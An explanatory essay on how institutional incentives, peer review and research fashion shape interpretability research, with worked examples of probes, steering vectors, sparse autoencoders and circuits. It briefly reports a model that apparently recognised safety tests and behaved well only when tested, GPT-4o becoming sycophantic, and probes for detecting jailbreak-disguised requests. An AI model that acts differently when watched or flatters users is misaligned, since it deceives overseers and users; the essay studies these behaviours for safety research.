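# How Institutional Incentives and Funding Shape the Goals of Interpretability Research

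## Ambitious and pragmatic interpretability, and the institutions that pay for them

Interpretability is the part of artificial intelligence research that explains a model's behaviour or internal workings to people. It is needed because of how developers build modern AI systems. They choose an architecture, a body of data and a training procedure, and training then sets the model's weights, which are millions or billions of numbers. Nobody decides in advance what those numbers will do together. The model passes each input through a series of layers, producing intermediate numbers called activations on the way to an output. A person can inspect every weight and activation and still not know why the model gave a particular answer.

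Mechanistic interpretability studies neural networks through their weights and activations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, defines understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or reach some other practical goal. This definition doesn't specify how much a researcher has to know. Some researchers want a complete account of how a network computes, while others want enough knowledge to solve a specific problem. Both groups need salaries, computers and models to study, and the institutions that supply these have their own goals.

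### Four basic methods

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations to detect a property. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) built probes that flag invented names, dates and citations while a language model is writing. For each token (a word or piece of a word), the simplest version takes the list of activations *h* from a layer near the end of the network and computes *p* = σ(*w*·*h* + *b*), where σ turns any number into a probability. Training adjusts only *w* and *b*. The training examples were the model's own answers, and a second language model searched the web and labelled each name or date in them as supported or unsupported.

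Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding or removing a direction in its activations. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes how to find such a direction, called a steering vector, for insincere flattery. Researchers average the model's activations over responses that flatter the user and over responses that do not, then subtract the second average from the first. When they added this vector to a model's activations, the model began to flatter users. Subtracting a steering vector also reduced bad traits that a model had picked up in training, but it lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test.

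A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to represent a model's activations using a few features from a large dictionary. One half of the SAE converts the activations into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and the other half reconstructs the activations from that list. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and the use of few active features. *Do I Know This Entity?*, a 2025 conference paper, used SAEs to find features that indicate whether a model recognises an athlete or a film. By pushing the activations along the directions of these features, the researchers could make the model refuse questions it was able to answer, or invent details about something it did not recognise.

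A circuit is a set of connected parts inside a network that together carry out one task. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero, which leaves far fewer connections to trace. One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of mark that opened it. The circuit for this has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Early in the network, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later component uses the first neuron to locate the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where it determines which mark comes next. The model still did the task when the researchers froze every node outside the circuit at its average value, but performance collapsed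 when they removed the circuit and left the rest alone.

### The two goals

Ambitious interpretability aims at complete or near-complete understanding of how a network computes. Leo Gao, the first author of the quotation-mark study, argues for it in a personal essay, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Two models may behave identically in every test for different reasons, and Gao argues that knowing the mechanism is the easiest way to tell them apart. Gao also expects future systems to look very different from present ones, and someone who knows why a safety method works is more likely to see when it will stop working. A Stanford researcher argues in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things because people designed and built them, and that biologists have not given up on understanding living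 things.

The goal is a long way off. Gao concedes that every existing method scores zero on the strictest available tests, and that full understanding may prove impossible. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) roughly measures the distance by the share of single weights that have an explanation of their own. The share was 15% in a sparse model of the kind Gao and colleagues trained, 9.6% in a second sparse model, 1.5% in that second model's ordinary counterpart, and 0.4% in Pythia-70m, a small conventional language model. The ordinary models resemble commercial systems more closely, and Gao and colleagues think weight-sparse models are unlikely ever to match the abilities of leading models, because sparse models are so inefficient to train.

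Pragmatic interpretability accepts partial understanding and judges work by its results on a concrete task. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2025), from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, is the fullest statement of this approach. The team advises researchers to pick a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that stands in for a goal involving future models, and to try the simplest methods first. A new method then has to beat a baseline such as prompting or fine-tuning.

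Their leading example is a safety test that Anthropic ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, apparently because it had become good at recognising tests. Researchers at Anthropic subtracted a steering vector for that recognition, derived from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and the rate rose to about 8%. They could do this with only a very incomplete picture of how the model recognised tests. This approach is risky because success on the proxy may not carry over to the real problem. A lie detector that responds only to open admissions of lying would do well on an easy benchmark but miss a model that deceives carefully.

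### One question, two routes

Language models sometimes invent facts about people, and an ambitious group would ask what happens inside the model when they do. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) explains how this can happen in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. A circuit that is active by default makes the model reply that it lacks the information to answer. When a question concerns someone familiar, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, a feature for known entities suppresses this circuit and the model answers. When the researchers activated that feature for a made-up name, Michael Batkin, the model replied that Batkin plays chess. The same error can occur without intervention when the model recognises a name but has no other information about the person.

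A pragmatic group would ask how to detect the entities a model invents. Obeso and colleagues measured whether their probe could separate invented entities from real ones, without investigating why the model invents them. They reported the probability that the probe gives a random invented entity a higher score than a random real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, the simple probe reached 0.87, against 0.71 for a more computationally intensive method that samples several answers and measures how far their meanings disagree. The training labels were imperfect; a human checker agreed with them in 84% of 50 cases.

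Neither project is purely ambitious or purely pragmatic. Anthropic acknowledges that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation and takes hours of human work on prompts of a few dozen words, and Gao's essay describes it as giving up some rigour to work on large models. On the pragmatic side, two of the people who worked on the probe, Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando, had earlier come across the entity-recognition features while exploring hallucinations with SAEs.

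The two goals are better seen as the ends of a range. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list both among six research orientations. They point out that models built to be easier to read, like the sparse ones above, blur the line because they pursue full understanding through a practical design change. The ambitious goal also shifts when challenged. One commenter on Gao's essay argued that no human could hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and asked why the aim should still be called ambitious if it shrinks to explanations that are merely sturdier than the alternatives.

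Curiosity-driven science differs from complete reverse-engineering in that it is a way of choosing what to do next rather than an end goal. The Sonnet 4.5 result began when someone at Anthropic wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards treating a test as real use, and this open exploration led to a practical tool. Gao, in contrast, wants ambitious work to pursue numerical targets. Nanda and colleagues believe that most people in the field favour curiosity-driven work, but find it hard to say how many are really attempting full reverse-engineering. Counting everyone who does "basic science" as part of the ambitious camp would therefore overstate its size.

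### The institutions and their four channels of influence

AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train the leading models, sell access to them and employ teams to study them. Universities pay academics and doctoral students, whose careers depend heavily on what they publish. Nonprofits such as EleutherAI and FAR AI do research on donations and grants, and startups such as Goodfire and Martian hope to earn money from interpretability. Foundations give away private wealth, and Sharkey and colleagues wrote their review for one of them, Schmidt Sciences. Governments pay for research through public agencies and can pass laws that require companies to explain their systems. One person may answer to several of these institutions at once. For example, Fazl Barez, first author of the 2026 survey, lists both the University of Oxford and Martian as affiliations.

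An institution can change research goals through the projects it pays for, the people it hires, the results it rewards and the models it lets researchers study.

Funding influences which goal researchers pursue because ambitious and pragmatic work differ in cost and in how long they take to produce results. Gao and colleagues had to train their models from scratch, then spent about a day of researcher time on each of three circuits, which they had chosen because they looked simple. A sponsor has to be willing to pay for such work with no useful product in sight. In their survey, Barez and colleagues rate the expected time to impact as long for ambitious work and short for pragmatic work, so a sponsor who wants results within a grant period has a reason to prefer pragmatic work. They also rate ambitious work as more robust to deception by a model, which gives a patient sponsor a reason to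 wait. These ratings are their own judgement, and they call the division of resources between orientations an open non-technical challenge.

Hiring can change what a field works on without changing anyone's opinion. Nanda and colleagues suspect that interpretability attracts people who enjoy basic science and that, as a result, the field does more of it than its value warrants. They also supervise newcomers through MATS, a programme that pairs junior researchers with established ones. Such programmes can spread a few senior researchers' taste in problems to many beginners.

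Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that reviewers accept papers for a new method alone and may dismiss a demonstrated use as "merely engineering". On the ambitious side, Gao complains that a researcher who holds a circuit to a stricter test may end up with a result that looks no more impressive than the last one, and nobody wants to write that paper. If both are right, academic rewards favour novelty over both usefulness and rigour, and so serve neither pragmatic nor ambitious interpretability well.

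Access to models limits what researchers can study, whatever their preferences. Most mechanistic methods need a model's weights, which the owners of the most capable models usually keep private. Anyone can repeat the work on persona vectors, because it used open-weight models, whose parameters are free to download, but only Anthropic, or someone it gives access, can trace circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Nanda and colleagues attribute part of the success of Anthropic's exploratory work to its researchers being among the first to look inside each new model, when there is still much to discover by chance.

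### Telling an incentive from a change of mind

When a team gives up on complete understanding and turns to practical tools, outsiders can't tell from the change alone whether its members concluded that the old work was failing or responded to what their employer wanted. The most useful check is to compare groups that have the same evidence but different incentives. If the evidence explains the change, these groups should shift their goals in the same direction, whereas if incentives explain it, their goals should differ according to who funds them.

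A rough comparison of published views counts against the simplest explanation, that companies want tools and universities want understanding. Orgad and colleagues, most of whom work at universities, want the field to judge research by the decisions it makes possible. Gao, who works for OpenAI, defends complete understanding, while the team at Google DeepMind, a direct competitor, has moved from that goal to the pragmatic one. But these views come from position papers and essays by people who chose to write them, so they are weak evidence of what the average researcher at either kind of institution thinks.

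Disagreement over the same evidence does not prove that incentives caused it, either. Probes built on SAE features have often done poorly on data unlike their training data. The Google DeepMind team counted this as one reason to put less effort into SAEs. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) attributes the same failure to training data that did not determine which features should generalize, not to SAEs themselves. Researchers can also disagree for philosophical reasons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes the pragmatic side because it sees explanations as useful models, to be valued for prediction and control. It doubts the search for one true algorithm inside a network.

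Timing can also help show whether evidence or incentives changed a team's goals, though it can be hard to interpret. A change that follows a run of bad results suggests evidence, and one that follows a new budget or a product deadline suggests incentives. Nanda and colleagues note that people outside the AI companies, including Buck Shlegeris, Stephen Casper and Jacob Steinhardt, had argued for a broadly similar approach. These outsiders had no need to please Google, which supports the view that the argument has merit. But the team credits several of them with making the points first, so the argument alone cannot explain why the team changed its approach when it did. The team says it changed because models had become more capable and ambitious work had disappointed.

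Dropped projects are the third thing to look at, and the hardest to find, because most never lead to a publication. A revealing case would be a team that drops a line of work for failing a standard that its remaining projects also fail.

Most of the evidence on these questions is testimony and correlation. Nanda and colleagues deny that they needed to prove themselves useful to Google and say they have a lot of autonomy. They know their own situation better than any outsider, but people are not reliable judges of what has influenced them, and few would criticise an employer in public. Correlations between funders and goals can mislead because nobody assigns researchers to employers at random. Someone who already prefers practical work may look for a job at a company that wants it. The company then changes where that researcher works but not the field's goals, unless its money also lets practical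 groups grow faster than the rest.

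## What academic publishing rewards

Academic AI researchers publish mainly at conferences. Anonymous reviewers score each submission, and a junior researcher's accepted papers make up most of the record an employer sees. Suppose a doctoral student is choosing between developing a new method for finding circuits and testing whether an existing probe helps radiologists catch an AI system's mistakes.

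Orgad and colleagues propose grading such projects by their usefulness. They call interpretability work actionable if its insights guide actions towards a goal outside interpretability, where an action is a decision that people would not otherwise have made. They grade the work on two dimensions, concreteness and validation. Concreteness is how precisely the researchers specify the action. A remark that a finding "could inform safety research" ranks low, and exact instructions for changing a model rank high. Validation is how much evidence there is that the action helps. A 2021 paper that described some layers of a language model as a key-value memory ranks low on both dimensions because it recommended no particular action. Other researchers then used the idea to edit individual facts in a model and showed that the edits worked, so their work ranks high on both.

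### Choosing a project

The radiology project takes more work from the start. *Application-Driven Innovation in Machine Learning* (Rolnick, Aspuru-Guzik and colleagues, 2024) describes what such work involves across machine learning. A researcher has to learn what the users need, win their trust, turn the problem into a task with a measurable result and often collect new data. Students do this under pressure to publish frequently, and they may learn from their own or others' experience that the major conferences are more likely to reject the result. Their courses usually present algorithms as a sequence, each more accurate than the last, with little about who will use them.

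Practical interpretability work may be scarce more because researchers lack outside partners than because publishing doesn't reward it. *is interpretability for control or for science*, a blog post by someone who attended a 2025 workshop on the subject, attributes the lack of practical results in older kinds of interpretability to a lack of outside experts. One speaker at the workshop had relied on two collaborators from astronomy and three from healthcare. If the post is right, more receptive reviewers alone would not lead to many more radiology projects.

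Few researchers test explanations on people. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers containing keywords related to explainability or interpretability. Of these, 253 contained terms suggesting that people had helped evaluate the technique, and 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, reported some form of human study. The search could have missed studies that used other words, and an explanation that helps an engineer repair a model can be useful without a human study. Even so, the low share suggests that researchers can publish explanation methods without proving that they are useful.

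Some teaching has begun to change. In spring 2026, Northeastern University offered a seminar, *Actionable Interpretability*, on making interpretability methods useful to model builders and experts in other fields. One of Orgad's co-authors works there, so the course does not show that interest has spread to a new group.

### Peer review

Orgad and colleagues argue that a new method is enough for acceptance and that reviewers may dismiss a demonstrated use as "merely engineering". If they are right, the student with the circuit method has no reason to spend another year testing it with users.

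Rolnick and colleagues list the objections that applied papers tend to meet, and the radiology paper is open to all of them. Reviewers would be unfamiliar with its data and might ask for results on a standard benchmark instead. They might also consider medicine a niche. A probe is a simple tool, and simplicity counts against a paper even when the simple tool outperforms complicated ones. Some reviewers even assume that anything so simple and effective must have been done already.

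Both are position papers, and many of their authors have a stake in the argument because they do the kind of work they say reviewers undervalue. Neither paper compares acceptance rates for applied and other papers. Orgad and colleagues' own examples also complicate the complaint. Two of the works they rank high on both dimensions, a technique for editing facts and an efficient form of fine-tuning inspired by interpretability findings, appeared at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences. Reviewers evidently do accept useful work when it comes with a new method. The radiology project has a weaker chance because its method is old.

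Orgad and colleagues think the problem is worse in interpretability than elsewhere because the field has no agreed measure of success. In most of machine learning, researchers have to show that a new method improves results on an established benchmark, and the benchmarks have grown harder, moving for instance from handwritten digits to objects in ordinary photographs. Interpretability researchers often compare their methods only with other interpretability methods. Orgad and colleagues call this "grading on a curve" and want comparisons with prompting and fine-tuning. Two benchmarks from 2025 have begun to provide shared tests. MIB compares methods for locating circuits and variables inside a model. AxBench tests steering, and prompting and fine-tuning often did better on it than interpretability methods.

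Benchmarks would not help everyone who does applied work, though. Rolnick and colleagues see reviewers' attachment to standard datasets as one of the main obstacles to applied work, because real problems rarely resemble the benchmarks. With a good steering benchmark, researchers could get credit for a more useful steering method, but the benchmark would not help the radiology paper and might give reviewers another standard test to ask for.

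### The workshop figure

Orgad and colleagues give only one figure on reviewers' opinions, from a workshop on actionable interpretability at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). For 21.8% of submissions, at least one reviewer complained that the work was not actionable enough, even though the workshop's call had asked for practical applications, comparisons with techniques such as fine-tuning, and realistic tests.

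The figure can't be generalized to the whole field. People with applied work were more likely to submit, which would make the field's true rate higher, but reviewers at this workshop had reason to look for the fault, which would make it lower. The call also invited papers questioning whether actionability should be a goal, which a reviewer might reasonably flag. The workshop had no rebuttal phase.

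One reviewer's objection was enough to count a submission toward the 21.8%. If each submission had three reviewers who judged independently, each would have to object to only about 8% of papers to produce that figure. There is no comparable figure from an earlier year or an ordinary conference, so the 21.8% can't show whether the problem is growing or whether reviewers elsewhere would have objected.

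### Citations and reputation

Published papers bring their authors citations and a reputation. In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) measured both for interpretability research in natural language processing (NLP). They built a network of 185,384 papers from those published between 2018 and 2023 at ACL and EMNLP, two leading NLP conferences, plus every paper that these cited or that cited them. They also surveyed 138 people, 61% of whom did not work on interpretability, and read the titles and abstracts of 556 influential or influenced papers to identify their topics. They defined interpretability research broadly, as any work that aims for a deeper understanding of how NLP systems behave or work inside.

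Interpretability papers did well on citations. Mosbach and colleagues found that a random interpretability paper from 2023 had a 57.1% chance of having more citations than a random machine translation paper. By the same comparison, only papers on ethics and on large language models ranked above interpretability that year. Most citations to interpretability papers came from outside the subfield, though this was true of other subfields too. A classifier predicted the subfield of most papers in the citation network, and on two sets of papers with known labels, it told interpretability from other work with 78.1% and 87.8% accuracy.

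Orgad and colleagues, two of whom worked on the earlier study by Mosbach and colleagues, cite it to support the point that interpretability's influence is mostly conceptual. Their summary is gloomier than the study itself. Authors cited the most influential interpretability papers mainly as background, but the study also examined 456 papers from outside the subfield that drew heavily on one of its ten most-cited works, and over 33% of them proposed new methods. Mosbach and colleagues present these as counterexamples to the claim that interpretability doesn't improve models. However, 28 of the 50 most-cited papers outside the subfield showed no strong influence from any interpretability work.

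The student learns from this that a finding can be widely cited even if no one uses it to build something. The study does not show whether demonstrating a use would bring more citations, because it compared interpretability with other subfields and did not compare applied interpretability papers with the rest. It also left out the big machine learning conferences, and the blogs and forums where much mechanistic work appears.

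The survey suggests that interpretability has a better reputation than many people in the field would recognise. Of the 138 respondents, 133 called it important. Christopher Potts of Stanford, however, writes in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that everyone in the field is used to responses ranging "from skepticism to dismissal". Respondents chose to take part, and 41.3% were doctoral students, so people with no interest in the subject may have ignored the survey. The survey is closer to Potts's account on engineering large language models, for which 31% of respondents thought interpretability unimportant, a higher share than for any other area in the survey.

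Some of the sceptics Potts describes think that AI is a branch of engineering, in which results come before understanding. Others say that interpretability is analysis by definition, so when an analysis leads to a better model, the improvement belongs to another field. Potts considers this definition too narrow and warns that it can affect how people see and fund the field. It would also deny interpretability much of the credit for applied work. For example, researchers found attention heads that continue a repeated pattern by copying what came after its earlier occurrence, and according to Potts this discovery led to better versions of a rival architecture. A sceptic could credit that success entirely to the architecture's designers.

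Potts accepts the criticism on safety. When an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o extremely sycophantic, people noticed the problem from the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knows, analysis of circuits or activations played no part. Potts wants the field to respond to its sceptics with more concrete improvements to models and deeper theory.

Not everyone in the field wants to win the sceptics over. According to the attendee's blog post, someone at the ICML workshop asked the panel how to interest outsiders who don't find interpretability very useful. One panellist joked that people who didn't believe in scientific understanding should "go add more GPUs or something", and the audience applauded. All the panellists then conceded that the matter was more complicated.

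### The job application

A student's record when applying for a research post depends on which of the two projects they chose. Rolnick and colleagues expect applied researchers to have fewer papers, because each takes longer, and to have published some of them in medical or environmental journals that a computer science department may not follow. Applied researchers' results are often on datasets that the hiring committee has never seen. Most research posts are designed for people who work on general methods, and committees often don't know how to judge anyone else. The circuit student's record is easier to judge because it has more papers at conferences the committee knows.

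Rolnick and colleagues also observe that many senior researchers who now do applied work moved into it only after they had secured a job and a reputation. This suggests that the reward system delays applied work as well as reducing it. It also means that people who succeeded with new methods later review papers and choose the next hires. In competitive industry labs, however, Rolnick and colleagues say that experience of taking a project from problem to deployment is an advantage. This is all testimony about machine learning in general, and they offer no data on who gets hired.

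### Rigour and the second look

Ambitious research has a similar problem. Researchers can check a circuit by freezing everything outside it at average values, as Gao and colleagues did, but the result depends on which text they average over. If they use only examples of the task, the rest of the network still supplies the circuit with whatever those examples have in common. Averaging over the general text used in training removes that information. A circuit that looked complete under the first test may fail this stricter one or need many more parts to pass.

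A paper that applies the stricter test to a familiar behaviour may therefore look no better than last year's. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao calls this an incentive problem with a social solution, which is for the field to value rigour much more. Gao doesn't name any paper that went unwritten or that reviewers rejected. The organisers of BlackboxNLP, a long-running interpretability workshop, offer some support from the publishing side. Their 2026 *Call for Papers* describes work that re-examines known results as "typically challenging to publish".

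Gao's own group avoided this problem. Their circuits passed the stricter averaging test and were far simpler than a well-known circuit from 2022, but the group got them by training a new kind of model. The paper therefore had more than rigour to recommend it, as did the useful work that reached NeurIPS.

Pressure for novelty therefore favours the first paper on an idea, whether that is a new way to find features, a new circuit or a new steering technique. Sparse autoencoders suited it well because they have many possible variants. The same pressure discourages follow-up work, which ambitious interpretability needs to confirm that an explanation is right and pragmatic interpretability needs to confirm that a tool works outside the laboratory. It therefore doesn't clearly push researchers towards either approach. The people Mosbach and colleagues surveyed noticed both gaps. When asked what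 interpretability research lacked, 25% of those who answered mentioned a unified, big-picture understanding, and the next most common complaints were about usefulness, better models and actionability.

### Changes to the rules

In April 2026, NeurIPS (2026) announced that authors in its main track would have to choose a contribution type for each paper. Most papers would be "General". The other types are "Theory", "Use-Inspired", "Concept & Feasibility" and "Negative Results". Reviewers use the same form for every type but interpret the criteria differently depending on the type.

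The guidance for use-inspired papers addresses several of Rolnick and colleagues' complaints. NeurIPS tells reviewers to expect unfamiliar datasets, to treat simplicity as a possible strength and to accept that a paper can be original without a wholly new method. The radiology paper would fit this category well, but much pragmatic safety work might not. Use-inspired papers must address a need of users outside the NeurIPS community, and the people who would use a probe for deception are often AI developers who publish at NeurIPS themselves.

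Stricter tests of old results gain less. A negative result has to contradict a widely held belief, so a test that refuted a famous circuit could qualify, but one that confirmed it or found it slightly incomplete would have to compete as a general submission. The guidelines for general submissions say that new insight from evaluating existing methods is as valuable as a new method, but Rolnick and colleagues attributed the problem to how reviewers apply such guidelines, not to their wording. "Concept & Feasibility" gives researchers room for ideas too large to validate in one paper, provided they are highly novel.

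Workshops have gone further. In 2026, BlackboxNLP created a special track for papers that reproduce established interpretability results with controls, such as running the same analysis on an untrained network. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's *Reminder* (2025) invited replications and critiques for that year's NeurIPS workshop, and warned that papers that downplayed important limitations would be rejected. In *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno planned that workshop's 2026 successor at ICML around the debate between pragmatic and ambitious approaches. However, ICML judges workshop proposals partly on novelty and originality.

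The actionability workshop returned in October 2026 at COLM, a conference on language models. Its organisers asked for work "demonstrating concrete improvements" (*Workshop on Actionable Interpretability@COLM 2026*, 2026). All seven also co-wrote Orgad and colleagues' paper, so the workshop and the paper are better evidence of one group's energy than of a general change of mind. For its 2026 conference, ACL offered a special theme on explainability, with a prize, and told authors to focus on the internal workings of models (*Main Conference*, 2026). Some of the suggested topics were practical, such as using explanations to find errors in training data, but submissions didn't have to demonstrate a use.

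Workshop papers usually count for less than main-conference papers in job applications, so the NeurIPS labels could matter more than any of these workshops. If NeurIPS publishes acceptance rates by type, researchers will also have a better way to compare how use-inspired and general papers fare, although authors choose their own labels and the papers may differ in quality.

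## Research fashion: the rise and correction of sparse autoencoders

Pressure for novelty explains why researchers look for new methods, but not why so many choose the same one. In 2024, much of mechanistic interpretability research focused on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). By March 2025, a team that had helped popularise SAEs suspected that the field had invested too much in them. One possible explanation for this concentration is herding, in which people choose a line of work because others have chosen it.

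### How sensible people herd

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) gives the standard economic account of herding. In its model, people who have no desire to conform for its own sake decide one after another whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each person has a private signal, a piece of evidence that is right more often than not, and sees what earlier people chose but not their signals. An informational cascade begins when a person's best option is to copy earlier choices regardless of their own signal.

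Suppose researchers are deciding whether to take up a new method, the method really is worth taking up, and each private signal is right 60% of the time. The first researcher follows their own signal. The second can work out the first one's signal from that choice. If the two signals agree, the second researcher makes the same choice, and if they conflict, the evidence is balanced and the second researcher tosses a coin. Three things can then happen:

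- Both adopt the method, with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + ½ × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48.
- Both reject it, with probability 0.4 × 0.4 + ½ × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.28.
- They choose differently, with probability 0.24.

If the first two researchers agree, their choices outweigh the third researcher's signal, so the third copies them. Others learn nothing new from that choice, so the fourth researcher and every later one are in the same position. After two researchers, there is a 48% chance of a correct cascade, a 28% chance of a wrong one and a 24% chance of none. If there is none, the third researcher starts afresh with the same odds. The worse option therefore wins in 0.28 / (0.48 + 0.28), or about 37%, of cascades. A crowd of any size ends up right about 63% of the time, only slightly better than the 60% for one researcher alone.

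If people could see each other's signals, the evidence would accumulate and eventually correct an early mistake. Cascades are easy to break because they rest on so few signals. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated that when signals are right 75% of the time, an average of ten new public signals raises the chance that the crowd is in the correct cascade after 1,000 people from 81% to 98%. If the first person's signal is even slightly more reliable than everyone else's, the second person defers to it, and the whole cascade rests on that one signal. Few physicists can check the evidence for every major theory, so Bikhchandani and colleagues expect a theory's success to depend partly on the reputation of its early supporters.

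Research differs from the model in several ways, some of which make herding more likely and others less. Scientists publish their evidence as well as their choices, which should protect them from herding, but the protection is weak if failed attempts stay unpublished, because newcomers then see many people using a method and few reasons to avoid it. Researchers can also change direction later, while people in the model choose once. The value of a method depends on how many others use it, since a popular method has better shared code but fewer easy discoveries left. And a field doesn't need everyone to choose the same method, even the right one, because its researchers can pursue several at once.

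### From small models to free tools

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) traces the rise of SAEs to two papers, first released in 2023, that applied them to small language models. The SAEs found features with recognisable meanings, including DNA sequences and legal terminology. In 2024, Anthropic scaled the method to Claude 3 Sonnet and OpenAI scaled it to GPT-4. In an early progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team listed its two main goals as scaling SAEs to larger models and doing more basic science on them.

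Much of this work judged SAEs by how accurately they reconstructed activations and how few features they used at once. These goals conflict, because an SAE that may use more features at once can copy the activations more closely but is harder to read. Researchers plotted reconstruction error against the number of active features and looked for designs that lowered the whole curve. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues presented their gated SAE as a "Pareto improvement", meaning that it did better on one measure without doing worse on the other. TopK SAEs from OpenAI and JumpReLU SAEs from the same Google DeepMind team were among the designs that followed. These designs differ mainly in how they decide which features may be active.

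In 2024, Google DeepMind also released Gemma Scope, a free collection of trained SAEs for its open-weight Gemma 2 models. A public website lets anyone browse many of the features with automatically written labels. Researchers with no budget for training SAEs could start from the released ones.

Gemma Scope's free SAEs influenced which models people studied, even when they were testing whether SAEs worked. In *AxBench*, a steering benchmark from Stanford, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) write that they preferred models with ready-made SAEs to save on training costs, so they used the Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They left out the 27-billion-parameter model, although Gemma Scope has SAEs for it, because no list of labels for its features was public. The benchmark's concepts also came from the Gemma Scope labels.

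### The comparisons of 2025

Wu and colleagues tested two layers in each model and sampled 500 concepts for each layer. For each concept, a language model wrote responses that contained it, and the training set paired these with responses that did not. The detection test measured how well each method could tell the two kinds of text apart. The steering test measured how well each method could make the model work the concept into its answers to ten ordinary instructions. Another language model gave each answer three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is low if any one of them is low. The researchers chose each method's steering strength using half of the instructions and calculated its score from the other half.

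| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1, a new method from the benchmark's creators | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Steering vector from a difference of averages | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
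| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

SAEs did worse than a simple steering vector at both detection and steering, and prompting was the best steering method tested. The poor detection result was partly due to how the feature was chosen. When the researchers used the labelled examples to pick it, the SAE's score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, so the SAE often did contain a suitable feature, but the automatic label pointed to a worse one. Even so, a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914, and picking a better detector did not improve steering.

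The second major comparison came from Google DeepMind. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues chose a task on which SAEs should have an advantage, which was detecting harmful requests that look unlike the training examples. They reasoned that an ordinary probe, which can use every number in an activation, might learn accidental patterns in its training data, and that a probe restricted to a few meaningful SAE features would be less likely to do so.

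They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts, including some harmful requests disguised with jailbreaks. Jailbreaks are phrasings meant to get past a model's safeguards. The harder test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks the probes had never seen. It also included harmless tasks built around alarming text, such as a request to repeat the text in capital letters.

The ordinary probe scored 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on the new data, on the same scale as the detection scores above. A probe using one SAE feature could not fit the training set. With about 20 features, SAE probes did well on familiar data but clearly worse on the new data, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap. The team also trained an ordinary probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. It scored 0.002 lower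 than a probe trained on the original activations on familiar test data and 0.048 lower on the new data, so the SAE had discarded some of the information needed for the harder test.

This result came from one task, on which the ordinary probe scored too close to perfect for another method to do much better. The team had also used SAEs to clean the probe's training data, which helped it. The result is therefore a poor measure of how far SAEs fall short in general, but the prediction that SAE probes would generalize better still failed.

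A broader study had similar results. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared SAE probes with ordinary ones across many datasets and concluded that simple methods could match the SAE probes. In a blog post about the project, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they recall repeatedly finding an apparent advantage for SAEs that vanished once they looked harder for a strong baseline. "We really wanted SAEs to win!" they wrote. In one contrary result, a team at Anthropic found a slight advantage for SAEs in detecting misuse related to biology.

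These studies were not fully independent. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both the broader study and the DeepMind tests, and Nanda also advised the Stanford group on choosing SAE features. The Stanford result is still the closest to an independent check, since it came from a different group working on a different task.

Smith and colleagues responded by putting less effort into basic SAE research, an early step in their team's wider change of direction. They still saw some use for SAEs, but thought that if SAEs were a real breakthrough, it would have been easier to find tasks where they beat simpler methods. They speculated that the field was "somewhat over invested".

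### What the scoreboard missed

The same team had hoped that SAEs would make any activation readable. Six months after Anthropic's 2023 paper, it felt it had learned little about whether they would. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team blames this slow progress on judging SAEs by plots of reconstruction error against sparsity. Perfect reconstruction would have been wonderful but was unrealistic, and nobody knew what a slightly smaller error meant for what an SAE could do. The team says it learned far more once it tried practical tasks such as probing and making models forget information.

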